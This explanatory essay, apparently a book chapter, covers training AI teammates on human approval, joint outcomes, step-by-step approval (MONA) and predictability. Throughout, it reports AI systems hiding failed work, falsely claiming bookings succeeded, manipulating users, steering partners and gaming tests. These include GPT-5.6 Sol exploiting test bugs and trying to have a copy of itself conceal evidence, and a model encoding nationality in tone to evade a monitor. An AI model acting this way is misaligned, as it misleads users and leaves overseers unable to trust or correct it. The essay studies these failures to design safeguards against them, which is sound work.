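Suppose a coding agent moves 10,000 customer records to a new database and 200 of them fail to copy. If it reports the failures, the developer rates its work 6 out of 10, because she now has a problem to fix. If it reports that the move is complete, she rates it 9, or 1 if she has already discovered the missing records. If the chance that she discovers them before rating is one in ten, hiding the failure earns an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Honest reporting earns more only if that chance exceeds 37.5%.

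The joint outcome is much worse when the agent hides the failure. The user could have recovered the records in an hour that day, but a month later they may be lost for good. People who know what went wrong can correct the agent's work, and rewarding the agent for good news takes that chance away.

An AI partner can also lose approval by contradicting a bad plan. Suppose 20% of a team leader's plans are bad. A partner that agrees with everything leaves that figure unchanged, while one that objects to half of the bad plans would cut it to 10% if the leader listened. But every objection risks making the partner seem less respectful, as the objective assistant did, and the leader may never find out that the objection was right. Training for approval will therefore tend to remove the independent judgement that made a second team member useful.

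The harm from training on approval depends on how much of the work's quality the rater can see. A cook in Overcooked who fails to deliver a soup can't conceal it, so the rater sees nearly all of the quality, and training on approval may do little harm. The rater sees much less of it when a coding agent changes 40 files, or when a research assistant reads 200 papers its partner hasn't read.

### Asking people later

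If people approve of the wrong things because they don't yet know the consequences, designers could wait and ask for approval in hindsight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this that avoids most of the waiting. They point out that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on the rater's forecast of what will happen, so an AI can earn a better rating by making the forecast rosier. For example, a shop's chatbot can please a customer by falsely assuring her that a television has the feature she wants, and she finds out only after buying it.

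In one method, a language model simulates what would plausibly follow from each conversation, and a rater judges the conversation after seeing those consequences. The researchers then train on these judgements instead of immediate ones. In an online study, people reached their goals more often with a model trained this way than with one trained on immediate feedback, and they were more satisfied with it. This suggests that in settings like this, the joint outcome conflicts mainly with early approval.

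Data from Claude partly support this. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm in rated conversations. When people had sent messages that the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", ratings were well below average. The method partly explains this, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to find these cases. But when people had adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average, and most of these people kept those beliefs. Hindsight corrects approval only when people find out about the harm, and someone whose AI partner has misled them may never find out.

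Judging in hindsight also works better for hidden mistakes than for unwelcome advice. In the database example, waiting a month might raise the chance of discovery to 50%. Hiding the failure would then earn 5 on average, less than the 6 for reporting it. But suppose the agent persuades the developer not to skip the tests before a launch. The launch goes well a week late, and she sees the lost week but not the failure that the tests prevented. She gives an objection full credit mainly when she ignores it and things go wrong.

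RLHS could help here by simulating what would have happened if she had skipped the tests, though the simulation then has to be right. A simulator that is too optimistic about her plans would teach the agent to agree with them. Real hindsight avoids this difficulty, but at the pace of Cursor's updates a company could release more than 140 versions before it heard about a fault that took a month to appear. (Designers can also collect approval before each step instead, which the next section covers as a safeguard.)

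### Asking other people, or showing them more

Independent raters have a clear advantage over users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person as it can to a user. It can still learn whatever works on raters in general. An outside rater also has no personal stake in hearing that a plan is good.

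Williams and colleagues tested a version of this by having a stronger language model check the conversations for harmful behaviour and removing the ones it flagged before training. This often reduced the harm. It stopped the booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to steer people away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. The checker was less likely to flag this, and users would find it harder to recognise. Mixing in standard safety examples helped less, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

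Carefully trained reward models may still do better than raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers this model scored highest neither reduced disempowering replies nor increased them much. That is better than a thumbs-up signal that favours such replies, but it wouldn't correct a teammate that already deferred too much.

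Expertise helps less than one might hope when experts see the same limited evidence as other raters. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were experienced programmers and could run the code, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained. The researchers checked correctness with larger sets of tests, written without time limits, which would be too much work to use for every output. In OpenAI's case, the expert testers noticed that something was off, but the company gave more weight to the users. Independent raters protect a designer only if they can stop a release that users like.

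Outside raters also know less about the human teammate. They can tell whether the database has all its records, but not whether the developer wanted to do the tricky part herself.

Showing raters more of the work addresses the cause most directly. OpenAI's researchers added visual cues to the robot hand video so that people could judge depth. Chandna and colleagues did much the same for a reward model by giving it the missing passage. In the effort model, both changes increase v, and raising v from 0.5 to 0.7 shifts all the effort from appearance to quality.

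In the simple version of the model, increasing raters' information from 0.3 to 0.5 has no effect, because effort on appearance still earns more approval than effort on quality. With diminishing returns, the same increase raises effort on quality from 2.0 units to 4.1. So a designer who gives raters a little more information and sees no improvement shouldn't conclude that information doesn't matter.

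As AI systems get better at writing persuasively, each unit of appearance may also earn more approval. If its value rises from 0.6 to 0.8, seeing 70% of the quality is no longer enough for a rater, and the AI again does best by abandoning quality. Raters would need to see more of the quality to prevent this, which is why helping people check an AI's work matters so much as systems improve.

Designers can also ask people only about things they can fully see. The developer can't judge whether the whole database is intact, but she knows whether the agent interrupted her too often or took over the part she wanted to do. Questions like these have a v close to 1, and the designer can measure the rest of the work separately. The wording still matters, because the sycophantic assistant did best on "Did it understand you?", which is also about something people experience directly.

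## How training on joint outcomes goes wrong

A designer who asks people only about what they can see still has to measure the rest of the work, such as whether every customer record reached the new database. A confident summary may sway a rater, but it doesn't change a count of records. However, agents can raise a measured score in ways nobody wanted, sometimes by influencing the person on the team.

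### Scores that an agent can game

Early in training, AI cooks deliver so few soups that they learn little from the score, so a designer might reward teamwork directly. *Beyond Partner Diversity* tested an obvious way to do this with teams of three AI cooks in Overcooked. The cooks earned a bonus for each handoff, in which one puts an item down and another soon picks it up. The table gives average scores over 12 training runs.

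| Kitchen | Ordinary reward | Ordinary reward plus handoff bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, where items pass along a chain | 105.1 | 48.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, where some cooks have easier access to supplies | 176.7 | 107.7 |

Scores with the bonus varied widely between runs. According to the paper, this was because some teams passed items back and forth to collect the bonus without getting closer to making a soup, while others largely ignored the bonus.

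This designer can drop the bonus and go back to counting soups, because making soups is the goal of the game. Outside games, the measured outcome is usually a stand-in for the real goal. For instance, a company wants software that works, but a training program can only check whether the software passes certain tests.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that the model does alone. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In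 another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
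| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so how METR counts a few attempts can change the result a lot. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR also thinks Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, which makes 270 hours look much too high. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

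METR was measuring the model rather than training it, and these tasks have no human partner. But anyone who trains on test results must also decide what counts as success, and must do so automatically for a huge number of attempts. If the grading program only runs the tests, every undetected exploit earns full reward. Training then pushes the agent towards the behaviour that produced the 270-hour figure, and a developer working with the agent gets software that passes its tests but may not work.

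Marking the exploits as failures helps only if graders catch enough of them. Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks honestly, while an exploit passes the tests 90% of the time. If graders catch a share p of the exploits, cheating succeeds 0.9 × (1 − p) of the time, which is more often than honest work does unless p is above two-thirds. On harder tasks, where honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, graders would have to catch more than 94% of exploits. So the reward for cheating is hardest to remove on the tasks the agent can't yet do.

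METR is somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence, and OpenAI's monitoring caught them. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, since such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that showed few such signs, because it might have learned to evade the monitors. Correcting the score whenever somebody notices a problem is therefore a reasonable policy for now, but it depends on problems remaining visible.

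### Partners that steer people

The expected team reward J(π, h) depends partly on how the person acts, so an agent trained on it can increase the reward by changing the person's behaviour.

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tried to produce such an agent. They trained it only on recordings of people playing Overcooked in pairs. They then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it or, in other kitchens, if it contained only tomatoes. A person who still played for the ordinary score would do badly under these rules, so the agent had to get its partner to play differently.

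One of its tactics was to leave a plate on the counter near the partner and go off to fetch ingredients. In one illustrated game, the partner put down an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup from a better position. The researchers found no example of this tactic in the recordings. But some recorded players did put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and the training method can join this to other moments in which a player picks up a nearby plate.

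A second version of the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. It stood between the partner and the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. The researchers hoped that blocking someone for a while would change what they did for the rest of the game.

Ten people played with the agents, for 30 games per agent and kitchen. In both experiments, the steering agents scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players. To check whether they did so by influencing the person, the researchers paired the agents from the second experiment with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the advantage seemed to depend on a partner who could change. Teams with a person also earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because any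 team earns little while its first soup is cooking.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* makes steering an explicit part of the reward. The researchers first trained five AI teams and gave each a quality score S between 0 and 1. They also trained a network that looks at the last 20 steps of a game and estimates the probability p that the play came from each team. The quality of the current play is then

Q = Σₘ pₘ × Sₘ,

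where the sum runs over the five teams. Besides the ordinary reward, the agent gets half of any increase in Q over the next ten steps.

Suppose there are only two teams, with quality scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If the current play looks 80% like the weaker team's, Q is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. If ten steps later it looks equally like both, Q is 0.65 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.075. The agent isn't penalized when Q falls, so it could collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the play get worse and then restoring it, much like the cooks who traded items. The agent's scores with people suggest that this did not become a serious problem.

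Thirty people played with the steering agent and with two others that had trained only with a wide variety of partners. Ten played alone with each agent, and the other 20 played with each agent in pairs.

| Setting in which the steering agent did significantly better | Steering agent | Other two agents |
|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline kitchen | 251.4 | 217.0 and 173.7 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination kitchen | 479.1 | 435.1 and 423.0 |

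The paper reports no significant advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. All five reference teams consist of AI agents, so the bonus rewards moving people towards the way AIs play well together. The paper acknowledges that the learned patterns may not include the kinds of cooperation people would prefer, and that such a partner could disrupt coordination between people or pursue the score at the expense of what users want.

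Steering isn't objectionable in itself, since a considerate human cook also slides a plate towards a colleague. A useful test is whether the steering would still work if the person knew what the agent was doing and why. Sliding the plate passes this test, because a colleague who learned that her deliveries counted double would be glad to get it, and she could also ignore it.

Blocking the onions is harder to classify. If the person doesn't know that tomato soups count double, the agent is making up for missing information in a game where it can't tell her. An agent that can talk couldn't justify blocking her this way. If she knows the scoring and wants onion soup anyway, blocking her takes away an informed choice.

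An assistant can manipulate people even when it leaves them a choice, though. The booking assistant learned to raise doubts about the weather so that users would give up on trips it had failed to book. They were free to go, but this was manipulation because few of them would have been persuaded if they had known about the failed booking.

Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can coach them, but one that is wrong about what people value will steer them efficiently towards the wrong goal. An agent that keeps insisting also loses time, because it isn't cooking while it stands in front of the onions. If its partner won't give way, the team loses the agent's work and gains nothing. The agent may lose goodwill too, since McDonald and Gonzalez found that people rated a cook lower when they thought it had departed from their settings.

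One possible safeguard is to limit how far an agent may move the person. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, write such a limit into the training objective. They compare the person's behaviour with how they acted before, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when nothing has changed. The training penalty is

λ × max(0, D − τ),

where τ is the amount of change allowed and λ sets how much any excess costs. If a cook who used to fetch onions half the time now does so 40% of the time, D is about 0.02. If she now does so 10% of the time, D is about 0.37. With τ at 0.1, the agent may cause the small shift for free but pays for the large one.

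In their navigation task, teams trained with this method reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% for teams in which only the AI adapted. A model played the human role, and the method has several parts besides the limit, so the result doesn't show how much the limit contributed or how people would respond to it. The limit also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so teaching someone a much better route can use up as much of it as tricking them into a much worse one.

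### Good scores without the person

An agent can also raise the score by leaving its partner less to do. The agent that ignored its human partner did this when targets were scarce. A person with less to do may lose skill and interest, but neither loss will show up in a short game.

Suppose a person scores 50 alone. With agent A, which does nearly everything, the team scores 90, but her own score without the agent falls by 2 points a month. With agent B, which leaves her a real share of the work, the team scores 85 and her own score stays at 50. After a year with A, she would score 26 alone. If she has to manage without an agent for a share f of the work, the averages are

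A: 90 × (1 − f) + 26 × f

B: 85 × (1 − f) + 50 × f,

so B is better once f is above about 17%. After two years the threshold is about 9%.

A's five-point advantage shows up in the first game, but her skill declines over months, so a test lasting an afternoon will always favour A. The same calculation can also justify A. If the agent is almost always available and the job is filing expense claims, her lost skill may not matter much, provided she doesn't mind losing it.

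### Rewarding the person's own gain

Instead of paying the agent only for the team's result, a designer can pay it for what the person achieves. This is how Gao and colleagues trained their Honor of Kings agent, in simplified form:

reward = task reward + 2 × (G − b),

where G is how well the player did on their personal goals and b, the baseline, is how well they would have done with an earlier AI partner.

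Suppose a win is worth 20 points and b is 12. A partner that does everything wins 60% of matches, but the player's personal score drops to 4, so the average reward is 12 + 2 × (4 − 12) = −4. A partner that creates chances for the player wins 55% of matches and raises the player's score to 15, so the average reward is 11 + 2 × (15 − 12) = 17. Training on this reward would select the second partner, while training on wins alone would select the first.

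The 30 players in Gao and colleagues' test preferred the agent trained for their gain, although their teams won slightly less often with it. The method can therefore make up for some of what the team score leaves out. But G is also a measurement, so it can have the same problem as other measured scores. An agent could raise a player's personal score by weakening every opponent and leaving the player the final blow, which would teach the player little. For a student pilot or a trainee programmer, the relevant gain is in what they can do without the partner.

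If the baseline b came from the player's recent matches with the same agent, the agent could also earn more by helping less for a while, letting b fall, and then helping again. Gao and colleagues avoid this by taking the baseline from a different AI, whose past results the new agent can't affect. Even then, the designer has to estimate b for each player, and if the estimate is too low, the agent gets credit for improvements it didn't cause.

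### Approving each step in advance

Gaming a test, steering a partner and lowering a baseline all involve acting now for a later reward. One remedy is to stop later rewards from influencing how the agent learns its earlier actions, and to have an overseer judge each action by its foreseeable merit.

The idea goes back at least to 2014, when Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. An ordinary agent picks the actions that best achieve a goal, whereas an approval-directed agent picks the action its overseer would rate most highly. Any long-term planning therefore has to come through the overseer's judgement. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA trains the agent only on the present step, but the overseer considers later effects when approving that step.

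In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step t to increase

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

the reward now plus all the discounted rewards to come. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

rₜ + aₜ.

Here aₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but must not base the approval on what the action led to. An agent trained this way has no incentive to set up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee. It can still plan over many steps, as long as each step makes sense to the overseer.

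The researchers tested MONA on a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that a rule based on the applicant's cash flow would be right 70% of the time and one based on nationality would always be right.

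With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it received almost no penalties (less than 0.002 on a scale up to 1). It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For two applications that differed only in whether the woman was Welsh or English, the model described the English applicant's finances more critically and then rejected her based on that tone. When the researchers changed the nationality on other applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

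The MONA version received the same rewards and penalties, but the reward for the final decision didn't affect how it learned to write summaries. It scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The method did lower its score, but in this case the extra points weren't worth having.

MONA loses this protection if the approval depends on results. In another version, a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the outcome served as approval for the summary. The model again learned to encode nationality in its tone. This kind of approval gives the agent a reason to influence whoever completes the task, even though it may look like a careful forecast.

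In one toy problem, an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If it delivers one box in 10 steps, it earns 0.90. If it first blocks the camera with a box and then delivers two, taking 25 steps in total, it earns 1.75. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the data the MONA researchers released and adds a small experiment.

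| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, which a designer with a new problem won't have. Heath replaced it with two simple models that predict whether an action will lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The resulting agent never cheated but usually failed. Heath trained it for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row isn't good evidence of safety. The experiment suggests that the hard part is building an overseer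 with enough foresight.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. How much performance MONA gives up therefore depends on what the overseer fails to foresee. A move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because experts would not have approved it.

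For this reason the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could still detect and correct. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating a year and a half later, so that advice may still hold, though by a narrower margin.

### How this differs from rating finished work

MONA and training on ratings both use approval as the reward, but MONA doesn't necessarily bring back the same problems. The difference is clearest in a job with several steps. Suppose a coding agent is about to move a developer's customer records and can switch off the error log before it starts. If she rates the finished job, switching off the log raises the agent's expected rating, because she is less likely to notice missing records before rating it. Training will reinforce that early step along with everything else that came before a good rating.

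Under MONA, an overseer judges the agent's decision to switch off the log when the agent makes it, by asking whether it is a sensible way to move records. It probably isn't, so the agent learns to leave the log on. The overseer only has to see no benefit in the step, and doesn't need to suspect a cover-up.

Splitting the work into pieces and rating each one doesn't achieve this by itself. Christiano and colleagues' reward model judged clips only a second or two long, but their agent learned to maximise the total predicted reward, so preparing for later clips could still increase its reward. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent was rewarded for its summary as well as its decision, and it still cheated.

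MONA doesn't prevent deception within a single step. When the agent reports on the job, a false claim that all the records arrived may still look better to the overseer than an honest admission that some didn't, and so may be approved. Flattery can win approval in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise designers to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and to combine MONA with methods that help people check the work.

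They also disagree with rating in hindsight, which Liang and colleagues proposed to reduce flattery. Hindsight corrects an overseer's mistaken forecast, but it also rewards the agent for whatever produced a good-looking result, as the loan experiment showed when approval depended on outcomes. Which problem is worse depends on the job. A shop's chatbot can't do much to change whether a television has the feature it promised, so hindsight seems the better choice. A coding agent that writes some of the tests for its own code can change what the developer sees later, so advance approval is safer.

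The same reasoning applies to steering. Suppose the cook loses 5 points of its own work by blocking the onions, and its partner's switch to tomatoes later earns 20. Ordinary training reinforces blocking because the team gains 15 points overall. Under MONA, the agent learns to block only if the overseer thinks blocking is a good move. A partner acting as overseer would probably approve of a plate left within reach and object to an agent standing in her way, but an overseer who cared only about soups might approve of both. Nobody has tested this, since none of the MONA experiments included a human partner.

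Farquhar and colleagues discuss how designers could improve the overseer's foresight by paying experts or running a prediction market. They warn that the traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high score, and never mention why. The overseer would then approve the summary and reward the cheating without knowing it. A designer who hires forecasters should therefore ask them whether the work will be good rather than what score it will get.

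## Predictability and the person who must monitor and correct

Approving each step in advance works only as well as the overseer can predict its consequences. A person working with an AI teammate also needs some idea of when it will fail, so that she can decide well in each case whether to let it continue, check its work or take over. A teammate whose failures she can predict may therefore be more useful to the team than one that fails less often but less predictably.

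### What predictability is

Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the AI will do, including where it will go wrong. Legibility is how easily she can work out the AI's aim or reasoning, or check its work, from what it shows. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separate the two by the direction of the observer's inference. A robot's movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can easily infer it from the movement.

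Suppose a robot arm is equally likely to reach for either of two cups that stand close together. Say 80% of reaches for the left cup start along a direct path, as do 60% of reaches for the right cup, because the two paths look alike at first. Seeing the direct path then raises the chance that the robot is reaching for the left cup only from 50% to 57%. If 5% of reaches for the left cup and 0.5% of reaches for the right cup start with a wide swing to the left, seeing that swing raises the chance to 91%. The swing is therefore more legible than the direct reach, though less predictable.

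Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that predictability and legibility can conflict. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) later studied people working physically with a robot. They found, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, that legible movement made the collaboration more fluent than predictable movement did, and that movement planned only to get the job done could harm coordination. Legible movement helps a partner who is waiting to learn which cup to leave alone, though it presumably helps much less if she already knows.

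Predictability differs from reliability, which is how often the partner does the job correctly. A clock that is always exactly ten minutes slow is never right, but anyone who knows this can still use it to catch a train. Predictability also differs from familiarity. A croupier who has watched the same roulette wheel for years still can't predict where the ball will land.

### Why joint work needs foresight

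*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives four requirements for people who work together. They must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Predictability matters because each member plans around what the others will do. For example, a driver who has to break the usual rules of the road to rush someone to hospital may switch on his hazard lights to warn others that they can no longer predict him.

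Their examples from aviation show what goes wrong without predictability. Flight computers have often left airline pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation can also compensate for a problem, such as ice on one wing, without telling the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the system can barely correct for it, and then take over too late or unprepared. Until then, the flight would have seemed to be going well if judged only by results.

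Klein and colleagues point out that an alarm with a fixed threshold usually triggers too early, so that it interrupts constantly, or too late to help. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask designers to ensure from the start that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it when they see a need. Users need both abilities, because foreseeing a mistake helps little if they can't stop it.

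Klein and colleagues also warn that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable. The more a system adjusts to its operator's style, the less willing the operator may be to adjust to the system. This is a problem for designers who train on approval, because a system that keeps adapting to one person's ratings will please her more on average but make what she has learned about it out of date.

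### Taking over the hard cases

Suppose a woman sorts insurance claims with an AI partner, and gets 80% of them right when she works alone. Partner A gets 90% right, but she can't tell from a claim whether A will get it wrong. Partner B gets 85% right. It is always right on three-quarters of the claims and 40% right on the rest, which she can recognise because they include handwritten documents.

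With A, she does best to accept everything, since any claim she takes over has an 80% chance of being right instead of 90%. With B, she takes over the handwritten claims, and the team's accuracy is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95.

The less accurate partner, B, makes the better team, but she has to spend time on each claim she takes over. If that time is worth c correct decisions per claim, the team with B is worth 0.95 − 0.25c, which is more than the 0.90 with A as long as c is below 0.2.

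| Cost of taking over one claim (c) | Value of the team with A | Value of the team with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 or more | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Once c passes 0.4, she should let B handle the handwritten claims despite its errors, because her extra accuracy no longer justifies her time. Penalizing mistakes has the opposite effect. If a wrong decision loses a point instead of earning none, the team with A scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the team with B scores 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.25c, so B is better until c reaches 0.4.

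An insurer would buy A if it tested the two partners alone, but would probably buy B if it tested each of them with the woman. Predictability contributes to the joint outcome here, so the designer doesn't have to value it for its own sake or ask her which partner she likes. The designer only has to measure the team with a real person in it, for long enough that that person learns which claims to take over.

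### Learning where a partner fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to test whether people do learn this. Workers on an online platform watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

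Accepting Marvin's advice gains 4 when the advice is right and loses 16 when it is wrong, so always accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, the expected earnings are zero. The researchers had generated the correct labels at random, so the workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

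Marvin's mistakes followed a hidden rule, such as failing on every small circle. On average, workers got closer to the best possible play as the game went on, though not smoothly. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker then made another mistake on a red one, and only after that ignored colour.

The researchers varied the rule, with 25 workers in each version of the game. Teams scored higher when one description covered all of Marvin's mistakes than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally scored lower when each object had more visible features, because more features could then be part of the rule. Randomness in Marvin's mistakes also hurt. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, more workers made the right choice as the game went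 on. But when it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share who chose correctly stayed close to half.

Small stakes may partly explain the last result. Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the rule, so accepting its advice there earned only about 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it was always right outside the rule. A worker who gave up and pressed the button lost very little. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably removed some who had tried and failed. Even so, AI systems with the same accuracy produced different team scores, and the insurance example depends on that finding.

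People's knowledge of a partner can also go out of date. In the same assembly-line game, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) compared different updates to Marvin. Updates that kept the old pattern of mistakes improved the team's performance. Updates that introduced mistakes where workers had learned to trust Marvin made the team worse, even though Marvin itself had become more accurate.

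The insurance example shows how this can happen. Suppose an update makes B right on every handwritten claim but only 84% right on the others. B's own accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. If the woman keeps taking over the handwritten claims as before, the team's accuracy falls from 95% to 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 83%. Users of an AI editor that can change every five hours, as Cursor's can, have little time to notice such a shift. Bansal and colleagues recommend penalising new mistakes on cases where users have learned to trust the system, which means giving up some accuracy so that what users have learned about the system stays true.

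### Training for the team's decision

If predictability improves the team's result, training directly on that result ought to produce it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this for advice that a person either accepts or ignores. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β. Solving the case herself costs the person λ, and she is then right with probability a. If the AI reports confidence h in its advice, accepting it is worth (1 + β)h − β on average and solving the case is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ. She should therefore accept when

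h ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

If a person is always right but loses half a point for the effort of solving a case herself, and a mistake loses one point (β = 1), she should accept the AI's advice only when its confidence is above 0.75. Below that threshold she ignores the advice, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's result. An AI trained for the team can therefore get worse on cases where it was already unsure if that makes it both confident and right more often on the others.

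The researchers trained two kinds of model on six datasets, two artificial and four about real decisions such as lending and predicting deaths in hospital. The models generally behaved as intended, making more confident predictions and giving up accuracy on the uncertain cases. Expected team value rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

But the points that the simulated teams actually earned rose in only three combinations, all with artificial data, and fell in all eight that used real data. For the simpler model of hospital deaths, expected value rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the points earned fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Expected value gives more credit for greater confidence in the right answer. With β = 1, a correct recommendation at 80% confidence counts for 0.6 and one at 95% counts for 0.9, but the team earns 1 point in both cases. Training could therefore raise expected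 value by making the model more confident, without improving any decision.

On simplified data, an exhaustive search that directly optimized points earned found better models for four of the six datasets, so the gains exist but ordinary training methods struggle to reach them. Bansal and colleagues answered the question in their title with "No" in the preprint and "not necessarily" in the version published in 2021. The softer answer fits these results better. The study also simulated people with formulas, under which they accepted advice whenever the stated confidence was high enough. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting advice this way could be dangerous in real work, because an AI can be confident and wrong when conditions change.

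### Noticing a fault

The woman in the insurance example has an easier task than many people because she can see in advance which claims are hard. Often a person has to notice from the partner's behaviour that something has gone wrong, which is easier with a predictable partner because its faults stand out.

Suppose an AI partner has a fault in 1% of cases, and 80% of faults lead to behaviour that surprises the person monitoring it. The partner also surprises her occasionally when it has no fault, by doing something sensible that she didn't expect. In 10,000 cases, there are 100 faults, 80 of which lead to surprising behaviour, and 9,900 cases without a fault.

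| How often sound behaviour surprises her | Surprises from sound cases | Surprises from faults | Chance that a surprise is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 80 | 29% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 80 | 4% |

She finds a fault about once in every three or four surprises she investigates from the predictable partner, but only once in about 26 from the erratic one, so she will probably stop checking the erratic partner's surprises. If she has time for 300 checks, she can investigate every surprise from the predictable partner and catch all 80 surprising faults, whereas she would catch only about 12 of the erratic partner's.

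Those 68 extra faults can outweigh a better average score. If the erratic partner earns 2 more points per hundred cases, it gains 200 points over the 10,000, but it is still the worse choice if each uncaught fault loses more than about 3 points. A designer who tests each partner on only 100 cases would miss this. Each partner has one fault on average in that many cases, so the designer sees the erratic partner's extra points and hardly any of its uncaught faults. Training on the joint outcome rewards this kind of predictability only if the data include rare faults and the score counts the full loss from each one.

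Some surprises are useful, because a partner that never surprises its human colleague can't show them a better way of working. The woman may learn something from the 1,980 sensible things she didn't expect, but only if she has time to look at them.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

A person who can't foresee a partner's mistakes may still catch them if the partner's work is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied how training affects ease of checking, using school maths problems with known answers. They first rewarded a language model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

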